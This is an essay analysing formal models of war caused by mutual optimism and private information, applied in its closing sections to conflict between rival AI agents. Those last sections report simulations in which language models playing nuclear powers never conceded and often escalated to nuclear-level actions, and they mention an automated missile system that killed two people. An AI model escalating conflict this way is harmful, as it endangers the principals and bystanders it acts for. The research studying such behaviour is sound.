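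The online appendix supports this with a small game. S chooses whether to negotiate, which produces the settlement, or to stand firm. If S stands firm, D makes the same choice, and there is a war only if D stands firm too. D knows the true state and S does not. Suppose D is either the strong or the weak type from the ultimatum model, and the settlement gives S 0.7 and D 0.3. If S stands firm, a weak D will negotiate because war is worth only 0.15 to it, while a strong D will stand firm because war is worth 0.65.

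| | If D is weak | If D is strong |
|---|---|---|
| S negotiates | S gets 0.7 | S gets 0.7 |
| S stands firm | D backs down, S gets 0.7 | war, worth 0.15 to S |

If S stands firm, it gains nothing against a weak D and loses 0.55 against a strong one. S therefore negotiates whenever q is above zero, even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that D is weak. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that S's beliefs are irrelevant, so the theorem cannot be used to judge an explanation that depends on beliefs.

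That conclusion goes too far. The size of q is irrelevant because S considers only the cases in which its choice matters, which are those where D is willing to fight. D knows the true state, so its willingness to fight means that war would be bad for S. S is drawing the inference the no-trade objection depends on, in a setting that makes it especially easy. The game does show how much that inference relies on S being able to get the 0.7 whether or not D agrees.

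Without unilateral peace but with the terms still fixed, a strong D will fight, and S can neither stop it nor offer it more, so war occurs whenever D is strong. S's beliefs don't affect this outcome either. Slantchev and Tarar themselves say that mutual optimism is not the cause of war when one side's preference for war is enough to start it and the other side cannot make concessions, and both conditions hold here. Their claim that war returns with sufficient optimism is correct here only if one side's optimism counts.

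The more telling case keeps unilateral peace but lets behaviour affect the terms. Suppose S gets a small bonus, ε, if it stands firm and a weak D then backs down. With a bonus of 0.05, S would get 0.75 instead of 0.7. Standing firm now gains S 0.05 if D is weak and still loses it 0.55 if D is strong, so S stands firm when q is less than 0.05/0.60, or about 8 per cent. In general, the threshold is ε divided by the sum of ε and S's loss from war with a strong D. Below the threshold, in the only equilibrium, S stands firm and a strong D fights, although either could have had the settlement.

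Fey and Ramsay exclude terms that depend on behaviour because such terms can cause war without any private information. That reason does not apply to this game, where war occurs only because S is uncertain about D's type. If S knew D's type, it would stand firm against a weak D, which would back down, and negotiate with a strong D, so there would be no war.

A small bonus also has only a small effect. War happens with probability q, which must be below the threshold, so the risk of war is at most about 8 per cent with a bonus of 0.05 and 2 per cent with a bonus of 0.01. S prefers the settlement to war against either type, and it stands firm because it is confident that D will give way, not because it is hopeful about the war itself.

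This game is consistent with the finding that the no-war theorem holds despite small penalties for backing down, because that finding relies on the public-event assumption that each side knows, when it stands firm, that war will follow. Here S stands firm without knowing this, and its bonus comes from the cases in which war does not follow. The theorem requires the public-event assumption when the terms depend on behaviour, but not when they are fixed.

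### Why a crisis is not a market

Slantchev and Tarar end their article by questioning whether results about trade should apply to crises. A trader can refuse a deal without giving the other party anything, however badly that party wants it. But in a crisis, a state that wants to avoid war has to offer terms that its opponent finds at least as good as fighting.

Trade and crisis bargaining also give the sides opposite reasons to mislead each other. A trader with good private information wants to hide it, because the other party will not trade if he finds out. But because traders with bad information stay out, a trader with good information cannot hide it if he wants to trade. In a crisis, a strong state wants its opponent to know that it is strong, so that it can get good terms without a war. A weak state also wants its opponent to think it is strong, so a strong state cannot easily prove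 its strength.

Slantchev and Tarar illustrate this with a handshake. Suppose two people must shake hands to trade. Only someone with favourable information would hold out a hand, so the gesture reveals that information, and the other person can withdraw. Now suppose a handshake starts a war. A strong state might hold out its hand because it is willing to fight, but a weak state might do so hoping its opponent will make concessions before their hands meet. The gesture is therefore evidence of strength only if it is dangerous enough to deter a weak state.

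In the ultimatum model, a weak D has a large incentive to bluff, because convincing S that it is strong raises S's offer from 0.15 to 0.65. A strong D gains nothing by proving its strength, since it gets 0.65 either from war or from S's offer, and S keeps the whole surplus from avoiding war. Slantchev and Tarar's claim that the strong benefit from revealing themselves therefore holds only in a model where D has some bargaining power.

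A further example shows how dangerous a convincing signal may have to be. Suppose that a weak D could settle quietly for 0.25, or mobilise its army, which would start a war with probability x and otherwise persuade S to concede 0.65. Mobilising is worth 0.15x + 0.65(1 − x), or 0.65 − 0.5x, to a weak D, which is more than 0.25 unless x is at least 0.8. Mobilisation can therefore prove that D is strong only if it carries a risk of war of at least 80 per cent. A strong D can accept even that risk, because war and the concession are each worth 0.65 to it.

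This is a good reason to doubt that governments learn about each other as easily as traders do. Fey and Ramsay assumed that each side could infer its opponent's strength from its willingness to fight, but before a war begins a government often sees only a threat, which may be a bluff. The contrast does not show that no-trade reasoning fails once the opponent chooses to fight. In the ultimatum model, D's refusal reveals that it is strong. S took this possibility into account when it made the low offer, but it learns D's type too late to make a better one.

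## What counts as optimism when the terms of peace are bargained over

In the ultimatum model, S makes the low offer when the probability q that D is strong is no higher than the threshold k, and Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic in exactly those cases. Fey and Ramsay reply in their 2011 draft that this use of the word is misleading. Part of the disagreement is only about terminology, but Fey and Ramsay also study bargaining in which both sides have private information, where the two sides behave differently.

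### What S is hopeful about

Fey and Ramsay object that Slantchev and Tarar apply two standards, calling D optimistic when it is likely to win a war, but S optimistic when its low offer is a good enough gamble. In the earlier example, a strong D wins with probability 0.75, a weak D wins with probability 0.25, and war costs each side 0.1. S makes the low offer at q = 0.7, even though it believes it has only a 40 per cent chance of winning and values war at 0.30, less than the 0.35 it could keep by making the safe offer.

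Fey and Ramsay add that the definition makes the result "essentially tautological", because it counts S as optimistic whenever S risks war. They are right that calling S optimistic is a matter of definition, but Slantchev and Tarar also derive a real result from the payoffs, which is that S will risk war when D is likely enough to be weak.

A weaker objection is that S and D cannot both be optimistic because only D has private information. Fey and Ramsay hold that optimism must come from private information, and that a side that knows its true chance of winning cannot be optimistic. Taken literally, this means neither side in the ultimatum model can be optimistic, since S has no private information and D has no uncertainty. But their own definition for fixed settlements has neither requirement, so a fully informed side that correctly expects more from war than from the settlement counts as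 optimistic under it.

In their 2016 draft, Fey and Ramsay point to an odd relationship between S's confidence and the risk of war. Below the threshold, war happens whenever D is strong, so its probability is q. At q = 0.7 the risk is 70 per cent, and at q = 0.1, when S is much more confident, it is only 10 per cent. More optimism therefore means less war, once S is optimistic enough to take the risk. (The draft has q going to 1 as S becomes most optimistic, which must be a slip for 0.)

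This is less damaging than it looks because, with a common prior, q is both the probability S assigns to D being strong and the actual frequency of strong opponents. A confident S therefore seldom meets a strong D, and when it does, war is just as certain at q = 0.1 as at q = 0.7.

### An empty bargaining range

For bargaining models, Fey and Ramsay define mutual optimism as an empty bargaining range, meaning that the two sides' naive values of war sum to more than the whole prize. They take this definition from Wittman and the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner.

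They call the empty-range definition logically stronger than their definition for fixed settlements, but for a fixed division the reverse is true. If both sides prefer war to an even split, their war values must sum to more than 1, which leaves the bargaining range empty. The range is also empty when the war values are 0.8 and 0.3, even though only one side prefers war to an even split. An empty range is therefore the easier condition to meet, so war without one is more telling.

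Fey and Ramsay admit that they have no reasonable definition of unilateral optimism under bargaining, because almost any side would prefer some division to war. This is awkward for them because they linked war to unilateral optimism in their models with fixed settlements, though they can still deny that optimism has to be mutual when the terms are open.

The two definitions give different results even in the kind of example Slantchev and Tarar use. The figures here are a new calculation from the payoffs above. S values war at 0.65 − 0.5q on its naive estimate, and a strong D values it at 0.65. The sum, 1.3 − 0.5q, is more than 1 only if q is below 0.6, but S makes the low offer for any q up to about 0.71.

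| q | S's naive value of war | Sum with a strong D's value | Bargaining range | Both optimistic, by Slantchev and Tarar's definition | Outcome if D is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.05 | empty | yes | war |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.95 | not empty | yes | war |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.90 | not empty | no | peace |

At q = 0.7, any division that gives D between 0.65 and 0.70 is better than war by both sides' naive estimates. S doesn't offer one because it is choosing between a low offer and a safe offer, not between an offer and certain war. The low offer gives S 0.36 on average, counting the chance that D is weak and accepts, while the safe offer gives it 0.35.

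The gap between the definitions also appears with other numbers. Let Δ be the difference between the strong and weak types' chances of winning, and C the combined cost of war. With a strong D, the range is empty when q is below 1 − C/Δ, but S risks war for q up to k = 1 − C/(Δ + C), a threshold that is always higher. If C is at least as large as Δ, the range is never empty. For example, if a strong D wins with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1, S will accept up to a 50 per cent risk of war even though some division always satisfies both naive estimates.

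The dispute over q = 0.7 is about whether to call it mutual optimism, not about what S and D do. Both definitions are useful. Defining mutual optimism as an empty bargaining range is closer to Blainey's idea, while Slantchev and Tarar's definition describes a government that wrongly expects a weak opponent. According to Chicago Policy Review, Bas and Schub use a similar definition in their study of secret alliances, counting mutual optimism as present when a state expects a weak opponent that is in fact stronger because of a secret ally. Their evidence therefore can't settle whether wars follow from an empty bargaining range.

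### A little private information on S's side

Fey and Ramsay next ask whether Slantchev and Tarar's result still holds if S also has a secret, even a very small one. Suppose S is usually the standard type but has a small probability ε of being a variant whose chance of winning is 0.01 higher against either type of D. Only S knows which it is. Let q be 0.5, so a standard S would make the low offer and keep 0.85.

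A model like this has many perfect Bayesian equilibria, because the equilibrium concept does not restrict what D believes after an unexpected offer. Fey and Ramsay therefore use the D1 refinement, which requires D to attribute such an offer to the type of S with the most to gain from making it. So D attributes an unexpectedly large demand to the strongest type of S, which loses least if D refuses.

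Slantchev and Tarar's result would require a strong D always to fight and a weak D never to. Fey and Ramsay show that this cannot happen:

1. If a weak D accepted every offer and a strong D refused every offer, both types of S would make the same one. Otherwise, the type making the more generous offer could switch to the other and keep more.
2. A weak D that can't tell which S it faces accepts the shared offer only if S keeps no more than a hair above 0.85.
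3. Now suppose that S demands 0.859. Under D1, D concludes that it faces the variant. War against the variant is worth 0.14 to a weak D, and the demand leaves it 0.141, so it accepts.
4. Both types of S would therefore rather demand 0.859, which contradicts step 1's assumption that the shared offer was their best choice.

A weak D must therefore sometimes refuse and fight. In a new calculation of one equilibrium that satisfies D1, the standard S keeps 0.85 and the variant demands 0.86. A weak D refuses the larger demand about 5 per cent of the time, just often enough to stop the standard S from copying it. If one S in a hundred is a variant, a weak D fights in about one crisis in 2,100.

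Fey and Ramsay conclude that Slantchev and Tarar's claim holds only in the "knife-edge case" where D has no uncertainty. They are right about the claim that war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic. But they go too far in saying that the one-sided model can't approximate one where D is slightly uncertain, because by their own account the chance that a weak D fights falls to zero as D's uncertainty disappears.

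### Two sides that may each be weak or strong

The differences become large when both sides are equally uncertain. In Fey and Ramsay's symmetric model, S and D are each weak or strong with equal probability. If they are equally strong, each wins with probability 1/2, while a strong side beats a weak one with probability 1/2 + a. War costs each side c, and S again makes a single offer.

The 2016 draft considers two more definitions of mutual optimism. One is that both sides are strong. The other is that their naive chances of winning sum to more than one, whatever war costs. The two are equivalent in this model, because a strong side puts its chance at 1/2 + a/2 and a weak side at 1/2 − a/2. Defining mutual optimism as an empty bargaining range is also equivalent, provided c is below a/2.

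Fey and Ramsay prove that if c is below a/4 and a + c is below 1/2, a strong D refuses every offer that either type of S makes. To get a strong D to accept, a weak S would have to offer so much that it would do better to bargain hard and hope D is weak, and a strong S would have to settle for less than it expects from fighting both types. War therefore happens even when only D is strong. This result holds in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium and doesn't depend on D1.

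The table adds a new calculation for a = 0.3 and c = 0.05. With these values, a strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time.

| S | D | Sum of naive war values | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | 1.2 | 1 |
| strong | weak | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| weak | strong | 0.9 | 1 |
| weak | weak | 0.6 | 0 |

In this equilibrium, which satisfies D1, a weak S demands 0.55 and a strong S demands 0.85. A weak D would be no worse off accepting 0.15 from a strong S than fighting. But if a weak D always accepted, a weak S would also demand 0.85, so a weak D has to refuse that demand three times in four to deter a weak S from bluffing. Only a little over a third of the wars are between two strong sides.

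War can also happen when it is too costly for any pair to be mutually optimistic. Fey and Ramsay state, without giving details, that if c is greater than a, an equilibrium still exists in which a strong D sometimes refuses a strong S's demand. With a = 0.1 and c = 0.15, a weak S demands 0.55, which both types of D accept. A strong S demands 0.65, which a weak D accepts and a strong D refuses half the time. One crisis in eight ends in war, although two strong sides each value war at only 0.40.

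### A continuous range of strengths

Fey and Ramsay also give an example in which strength varies continuously. Each side's type, t_S for S and t_D for D, is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. S wins with probability 1/2 + (t_S − t_D)/4, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A side of type t naively values war at 11/40 + t/4, so the bargaining range is empty only if the two types sum to more than 1.8.

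In the equilibrium, every type of S makes a different demand, so D can work out S's strength from the demand. The weakest S asks for 0.40 and the strongest for about 0.83. Because a weaker S would like to pass for a stronger one, larger demands must carry a larger risk of rejection. By the formula in the appendix, 80 per cent of D's types accept the weakest S's demand, but fewer than 10 per cent accept the strongest's.

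Calculated by area, about 75 per cent of all pairs in Fey and Ramsay's diagram fight, while only 2 per cent have an empty bargaining range. Every pair with an empty range fights, so an empty range is sufficient for war here, but fewer than 3 per cent of wars involve one. The other definition of optimism, which requires the two chances of winning to sum to more than one, covers half of all pairs. Meeting it isn't sufficient for war, because an S of type 0.95 and a D of type 0.075 do so and still settle.

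The general result is that an empty range cannot be both necessary and sufficient for war in any D1 equilibrium of a symmetric model like this one. Fey and Ramsay first show that every type of S, except perhaps the weakest, makes an offer that some types of D accept and others refuse. The rest of the proof is short:

1. The strongest S makes an offer that some D accepts. Call that D's type t, and choose it to be above the weakest. The two don't fight.
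2. If their bargaining range is empty, an empty range is not sufficient for war.
3. If it isn't empty, exchange the roles, so that S is of type t and D is the strongest. By symmetry, this range isn't empty either.
4. Some D refuses type t's offer, so the strongest D must refuse it. War happens without an empty range, which is therefore not necessary.

(The 2011 draft proves this for a continuum of types. The 2016 draft extends it to any number of types, but the proof still relies on choosing one type arbitrarily close to another, which a finite list doesn't always allow.)

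### Whether two uncertain sides can compromise

The 2016 draft adds a theorem that when both sides are uncertain about who would win, every equilibrium that satisfies D1 has some chance of war, unless S demands the whole prize and D hands it over. By contrast, in the original ultimatum model, where uncertainty is one-sided, S offers 0.65 at q = 0.8 and there is never a war.

Suppose there were an equilibrium with no war in which D kept something. All types of S would have to make the same demand, because a type that asked for less could safely ask for more. But if S asked for slightly more than expected, D would believe it faced the strongest type of S. Even the strongest D expects less from fighting that type than from fighting an average one, so it would accept a slightly worse deal. Every type of S would therefore raise its demand, so this could not be an equilibrium.

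It follows that war has a positive probability whenever even a few types of D value war above zero. There would still be some risk of war even if every type of S and nearly every type of D preferred giving up the entire prize to fighting. Fey and Ramsay take this as proof that war needs hardly any optimism. But the theorem sets no lower limit on the risk, which may be tiny.

The theorem also depends heavily on D1. The example with a = 0.1 and c = 0.15 has an equilibrium without war, in which every S keeps 0.60 and every D accepts 0.40. A strong D refuses any larger demand because it assumes that the demand comes from a weak S. Both types of S do better than in the equilibrium where one crisis in eight leads to war, and neither type of D does worse. D1 rules out this peaceful equilibrium because it requires D to believe that any S who demands 0.61 is strong. That belief is reasonable, but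 the theorem applies only if governments hold it.

The disagreement is about what happens in the models. In the one-sided model, a weak D never fights. With private information on both sides, weak types often fight, and under D1 some risk of war nearly always remains. Fey and Ramsay attribute this to relatively strong types making larger demands to show their strength. A rather weak S fights more often than a very weak one, but the mutual optimism explanation implies that neither should fight.

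Yet Slantchev and Tarar had already named costly signalling as one way mutual optimism leads to war, and the large demands in Fey and Ramsay's model are such signals. The two pairs therefore largely agree about how private information leads to war, but disagree about whether to call the result mutual optimism when the sides' hopes are modest.

### Optimism without a common prior

Economists who study bargaining often define optimism instead as a difference in the sides' starting beliefs. In *Optimism and Bargaining Inefficiency* (Li and Wong 2011), two players are mutually optimistic when each rates its own chance of receiving a payment during the talks higher than the other does. If this optimism is strong but unlikely to last, they delay agreement until the uncertainty is over. Even very patient players lose from the delay.

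In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Muhamet Yildiz studies players who are optimistic about their bargaining power, which he measures by their chance of making the offers. Such optimism alone cannot delay agreement, but it can cause long delays when the players learn as they bargain, because each waits for events to persuade the other. If they learn slowly enough, they agree at once.

According to Yildiz, the argument that no settlement can satisfy two optimists comes from a model of negotiation with only two periods and depends critically on that feature. Suppose, for example, that two players are dividing a dollar, each is 80 per cent sure of making the next offer, and a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today. If tomorrow is the last chance to agree, whoever makes the offer then will take everything. Each player therefore expects 80 cents, worth 72 cents today, and no division of the dollar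 gives both that much. If there is no last day, the player making tomorrow's offer must leave the other at least as much as it would expect from waiting. Each then expects only about 52 cents, worth 47 today, so they can agree immediately.

In *Bargaining with Optimism*, a review of this research, Yildiz (2011) also reports that optimistic players with a nearby deadline wait until the last period before it. Governments facing an ultimatum may well do the same. But his players are optimistic about the negotiation, not about what happens if it fails. If two governments each expect so much from war that no division satisfies both, and either can attack today, a longer negotiation won't by itself restore the bargaining range. His players also lack a common prior, so the results don't show that rational opponents who share one would stay optimistic.

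### Optimism from a mistake

*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) explains how countries might come to expect too much from war. In its model, two countries are each rich or poor with equal probability, and each knows only its own wealth. If they stay at peace, each keeps what it has. If they fight, the winner takes the combined wealth minus a cost, and the loser gets nothing. A rich country is likely to beat a poor one, and two equally wealthy countries have the same chance of winning.

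A country that reasons correctly sees that a rich enemy is worth more to defeat but harder to beat. A naive country knows its average chance of winning and the average spoils, but multiplies them as if they were unrelated. Suppose that an enemy is equally likely to be rich, with wealth 1, or poor, with wealth 0, and that the winner takes the wealth of both countries. A rich country beats a poor one 90 per cent of the time and another rich one half the time. Ignoring the cost of war, the correct value of war to a rich country is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. The naive value is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Peace is worth 1, so if the cost of war is small, two naive rich countries both prefer war, but both would prefer peace if they reasoned correctly.

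The article proves that the mistake always raises the expected value of war if a country's chance of winning increases with its own type and the spoils increase with its rival's. The condition about spoils is essential. In Fey and Ramsay's models and in Slantchev and Tarar's, the prize has a fixed size, so it doesn't depend on the rival's type and the mistake has no effect. The explanation therefore fits wars of plunder better than disputes over a province.

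This mistake also differs from relying on a naive estimate in Fey and Ramsay's sense. Their naive country correctly averages the value of war over all possible opponents but draws no inference from the opponent's choices. The 2019 article's main model leaves out choices altogether, so it doesn't need to specify whether one side can start a war alone, but it also can't predict when war will happen. The article supports mutual optimism as an explanation for war when the optimism comes from faulty reasoning. It does not affect the no-trade objection, which is about rational opponents.

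Debs, by contrast, argues that mutual optimism "does stand as a rationalist explanation for war" once we recognise how hard it is for countries to work out their enemies' motives. This shifts the problem from judging an enemy's strength to judging its intentions. A government that sees its rival mobilise may learn little about who would win, because it can't tell whether the rival is confident of victory or afraid of being attacked.

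## AI agents that can escalate alone

Groups of AI agents already trade large sums and recommend actions to battlefield commanders, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. These agents act for principals, the people, firms or states that deploy them. When two principals are rivals, what each agent should infer from the other's behaviour depends on who can start a conflict and who can stop it.

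### Who can start it and who can stop it

Suppose two firms let AI agents manage a supply contract. The contract renews at last year's price unless both agents agree to go to an arbitrator, who will pick one side's figure and charge both for the hearing. Arbitration, the conflict in this example, therefore requires both sides' consent. If the supplier's agent is willing to go, the buyer's agent should consider what the supplier knows before agreeing.

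Suppose two rival states let AI agents command their cyber forces, and either agent can attack the other state's power grid. This setup follows the unilateral rule. An agent that holds back keeps the peace only if the other does too, so each should take into account what the other's restraint implies.

The ultimatum model fits a patent dispute. The patent holder's agent offers a licence at one price, and the manufacturer's agent either accepts it or goes to court. The manufacturer's agent starts the lawsuit, but the patent holder's agent could have prevented it by asking for less.

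Human oversight does not necessarily change the rule that either state can start a war alone. Hammond and colleagues mention US legislation that requires human oversight of decisions about nuclear strategy. An official who must approve a launch can stop his own side's agent, but the other state still has no veto. They also describe a US missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003 and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it and chose to trust it.

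### Published theory on conflict between AI systems

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists reasons why systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human capabilities, might fight even though another outcome would be better for all of them. The post builds on Fearon's explanations of war and is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*

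Clifton lists private information about an agent's strength or willingness to fight as one cause of conflict. An agent may think its opponent is so likely to back down that fighting is worth the risk. If each side learned exactly how willing the other was to fight, peaceful equilibria would become available. Clifton also lists an inability to commit to an agreement and commitments to incompatible demands.

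Clifton adds that some preferences, such as spite, make conflict more likely. We can measure this effect by how much the bargaining range shrinks. If war costs each side 0.1 and D values each unit of harm to S at half a unit of its own gain, D's effective cost of war falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, and the bargaining range shrinks by a third.

Hammond and colleagues, citing Slantchev and Tarar, describe how the risk-return trade-off can make talks between agents fail. They warn that general progress in AI may not solve this, because the problem comes from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model to war between people and AI, and argues that information failures are especially likely there because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

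These works apply the theory of private information and bargaining to AI, but Clifton classifies conflicts by their causes rather than by who can start them. The four implications below are new inferences from the models of Fey and Ramsay and of Slantchev and Tarar, not published findings about AI. The figures are also new calculations.

### The same model on both sides

Developers build many AI systems on the same base model, so two rival agents may start out with the same beliefs. That would satisfy the no-war theorem's assumption of a common prior. But the theorem also assumes that war requires both sides' consent, so it would not rule out war between agents that can each attack alone.

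Suppose the two agents command their states' cyber forces. Each state's readiness is high, medium or low with equal probability, and each agent knows only its own state's level. The better-prepared state wins 90 per cent of the time, and equally prepared states have even chances. If neither attacks, the states split a good of size 1 equally. Conflict reduces each state's payoff by 0.1.

| Readiness | Naive chance of winning | Naive value of conflict | Choice if either can attack |
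|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.77 | 0.67 | attack |
| medium | 0.50 | 0.40 | attack |
| low | 0.23 | 0.13 | hold back |

An agent with high readiness attacks. An opponent that holds back must then have medium or low readiness, and an agent with medium readiness would beat such an opponent 70 per cent of the time. Attacking is worth 0.6 to the medium-readiness agent, more than the settlement's 0.5, so it attacks too. Two agents avoid conflict only if both have low readiness, so conflict happens in eight of the nine equally likely pairs.

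If both agents had to agree to fight, none of these pairs would fight. A high-readiness agent would expect only other high-readiness agents to agree, and an even fight is worth 0.4. The agents have the same prior and the same private information under both rules.

A shared prior is still useful under mutual consent, because without it two overconfident agents could both agree to fight. But agents built on the same base model may not share a prior. A state that trains its agent on boastful accounts of its own forces gives that agent a different starting belief, not just different evidence.

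Hammond and colleagues describe another reason similar agents might avoid conflict. The argument is that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's. If it attacks, the copy probably will too, so it should hold back. This works in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the two copies are in the same position, but private information can put them in different positions.

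In the cyber example, an agent with high readiness expects 0.67 if all such agents attack and 0.5 if none do, so it would attack even if its choice determined what all copies with high readiness do. Given that those copies attack, an agent with medium readiness also does better by attacking, because it expects 0.40 if all copies with medium readiness attack and 0.33 if they hold back.

The argument would imply peace if the agents chose a plan before learning their readiness, because never attacking gives each a payoff of 0.5, while the equilibrium plan gives each about 0.41. But it is hard to keep an agent to the peaceful plan once it learns that its own state is well prepared.

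### Better strategic inference

Agents that reason well about each other may fight more often than agents that don't. If both agents in the cyber example relied on their naive estimates, only those with high readiness would attack, and five of the nine pairs would fight instead of eight. The same effect appeared in the dice game, where 35 of 36 rolls led to a contest once both players had drawn the inference.

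Both states would therefore do better if neither agent drew it. But each state gains by deploying an agent that draws it, whichever agent its rival deploys. The table gives a state's average result before the state learns its own readiness.

| | Rival's agent is naive | Rival's agent draws the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent is naive | 0.444 | 0.378 |
| Own agent draws the inference | 0.467 | 0.411 |

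Choosing which agent to deploy is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the rival's agent is naive, a state gains by deploying the better reasoner, which wins extra fights when its own readiness is medium and the rival's is low. A naive agent is also easy to exploit if the rival has already deployed the better reasoner. Both states therefore deploy the better reasoner, and each gets a payoff of 0.411 instead of the 0.444 it would get if both agents were naive.

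Better inference tends to make conflict more likely when strength lies on a single scale, but it can prevent attacks when each kind of force has its own counter. In the poison-gas example, better inference reduced the number of fighting pairs from eight to five.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. This could help agents that are trying to cooperate, but between rivals that can each attack, it could also speed up the inference that removes the last peaceful pairs. Most of the students in Carrillo and Palfrey's experiment failed to complete this inference, so human play is a poor guide to how often such agents would fight.

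### Informing one agent

An agent might learn its opponent's secrets by breaking into the opponent's files. If the opponent runs on a model that anyone can download, the agent might also run a copy and test what the opponent would do. Such an agent would make fewer mistakes but could cause more conflict. In the poison-gas example, informing one country raises the number of pairs that fight from five to seven.

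Informing both countries has the opposite effect. A type B country would then attack a type A country, though A would not attack B, and type A would still attack type C. The other pairs would stay at peace, so only four of the nine would fight. In this example, the danger is greatest when one country knows everything and the other has to guess.

The result also depends on the terms of peace being fixed. In the ultimatum model, if S learned D's type, it would always make an offer that D accepts. Giving one negotiator better information can therefore prevent a patent lawsuit, even though giving it to one of two cyber commanders may cause an attack.

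*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a way to avoid the halfway point, in which agents can reveal private information on condition that the other commits to a particular course. The paper proves a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes agents can sustain in equilibrium. The theorem gives conditions under which the agents reach an outcome that they could not both improve on even after learning all the private information. The paper also shows how computer programs could carry out the exchange.

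Clifton describes an agent whose information includes both its military strength and the design of a secret weapon. It could reveal both if its opponent first committed not to exploit the design. The two could then replace war with a lottery that gives each its true chance of winning. In the cyber example, a high-readiness agent facing a low-readiness one would get 0.9 on average from the lottery, compared with 0.8 from fighting, and its opponent would get 0.1 instead of nothing. But whoever lost the lottery could still attack, so the agents also need a way to bind themselves to the result.

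Clifton suggests that AGIs could let opponents inspect copies of them, which people cannot do, but he also gives reasons this might fail. Early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors that prove their intentions, and building more transparent systems could put an agent at a disadvantage while its rival prepares. For very complex agents, the only way to learn how willing they are to fight may be to run simulations that take a lot of computation.

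He also warns that small improvements in disclosure or commitment could make conflict worse, even if perfect versions of both would end it. His example for commitment is that agents might make more threats if their threats were more credible. The poison-gas example shows how the same problem can arise with disclosure, since informing one country increases the fighting while informing both reduces it.

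### Requiring both agents to confirm

If neither agent in the cyber example could attack until both confirmed, the no-war theorem would apply, and conflict would fall from eight pairs in nine to none. A marketplace that hosts two trading agents could enforce this rule by blocking any hostile move that both had not confirmed. Hammond and colleagues similarly propose regulations that would impose pauses on interacting systems, as exchanges did when they halted trading during the 2010 flash crash. Rival states, however, have no third party to halt their agents in this way.

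The rule also makes an agent with high readiness accept the even split when attacking an opponent with low readiness would be worth 0.8 to it. This is Slantchev and Tarar's objection to the no-war theorem. As in their model of a permanent hot line, the weaker side has no reason to offer better terms.

An agent that already knows its readiness may therefore refuse the rule. Suppose both agents say at the same time whether they accept it, and it takes effect only if both do.

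1. An agent with high readiness expects 0.67 without the rule and 0.5 with it, so it refuses and attacks.
2. An agent with medium readiness expects only 0.40 without the rule, so it would seem to gain by accepting. But its answer matters only if the other agent accepts, and an agent that accepts has medium or low readiness. Refusing and attacking such an opponent is worth 0.6, so it refuses too.
3. Only agents with low readiness are left to accept. The rule takes effect between two of them, and they would have kept the peace without it.

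Refusing the rule amounts to choosing to attack, and the agents infer the same thing from acceptance as they did from restraint. If the agents adopt the rule at this stage, it prevents no conflict.

The principals could agree to the rule before either knows how ready its forces will be. Each then expects 0.5 with the rule and about 0.41 without it, so both gain. They would still need a way to enforce it, because a state that later turned out to be well prepared would want to withdraw.

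Even an early agreement needs different terms if one state is known to be stronger. A state that is certain to have high readiness expects 0.67 without the rule, so it would reject the rule with an even split but accept it with a 70 per cent share. The other state would accept the remaining 0.3 if it did not yet know its own readiness, because it would expect 0.13 from being attacked. If it already knew that its forces were just as good, it would expect 0.4 from fighting and would reject these terms.

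### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises, mostly under rules that let either side escalate alone. In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in control of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Rivera's team tested five models, which could choose among 27 actions in scenarios that began neutrally, with an invasion or with a cyber-attack. All five were prone to sudden escalation.

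Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Nine games had no deadline before the 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, but six of those ended in a decisive win well before their deadlines.

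On each turn, both models chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions, which ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which it did not have to follow. Territory shifted towards the side that chose the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. Either side could therefore escalate without the other's agreement. A side could end the crisis alone only by surrendering.

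No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action chosen, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7 per cent of actions. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher, though not all of these choices were nuclear strikes, because some of the higher levels are threats to attack cities. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent reduced its own level only a quarter of the time.

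Strategic nuclear war happened three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused the other two by turning lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced by a more extreme one to represent an accident. If each side had an independent 10 per cent chance, then on turns when both acted at that level, at least one accident would happen 19 per cent of the time, and both sides would have one only 1 per cent of the time. Requiring both sides to confirm any escalation could therefore prevent most accidental ones, whatever the agents infer.

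The games between copies of the same model provide no evidence that sharing a model leads to peace. Two copies of Claude fought to a decisive result in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once, and these two games used different scenarios, so they are weak evidence about the effect of similarity.

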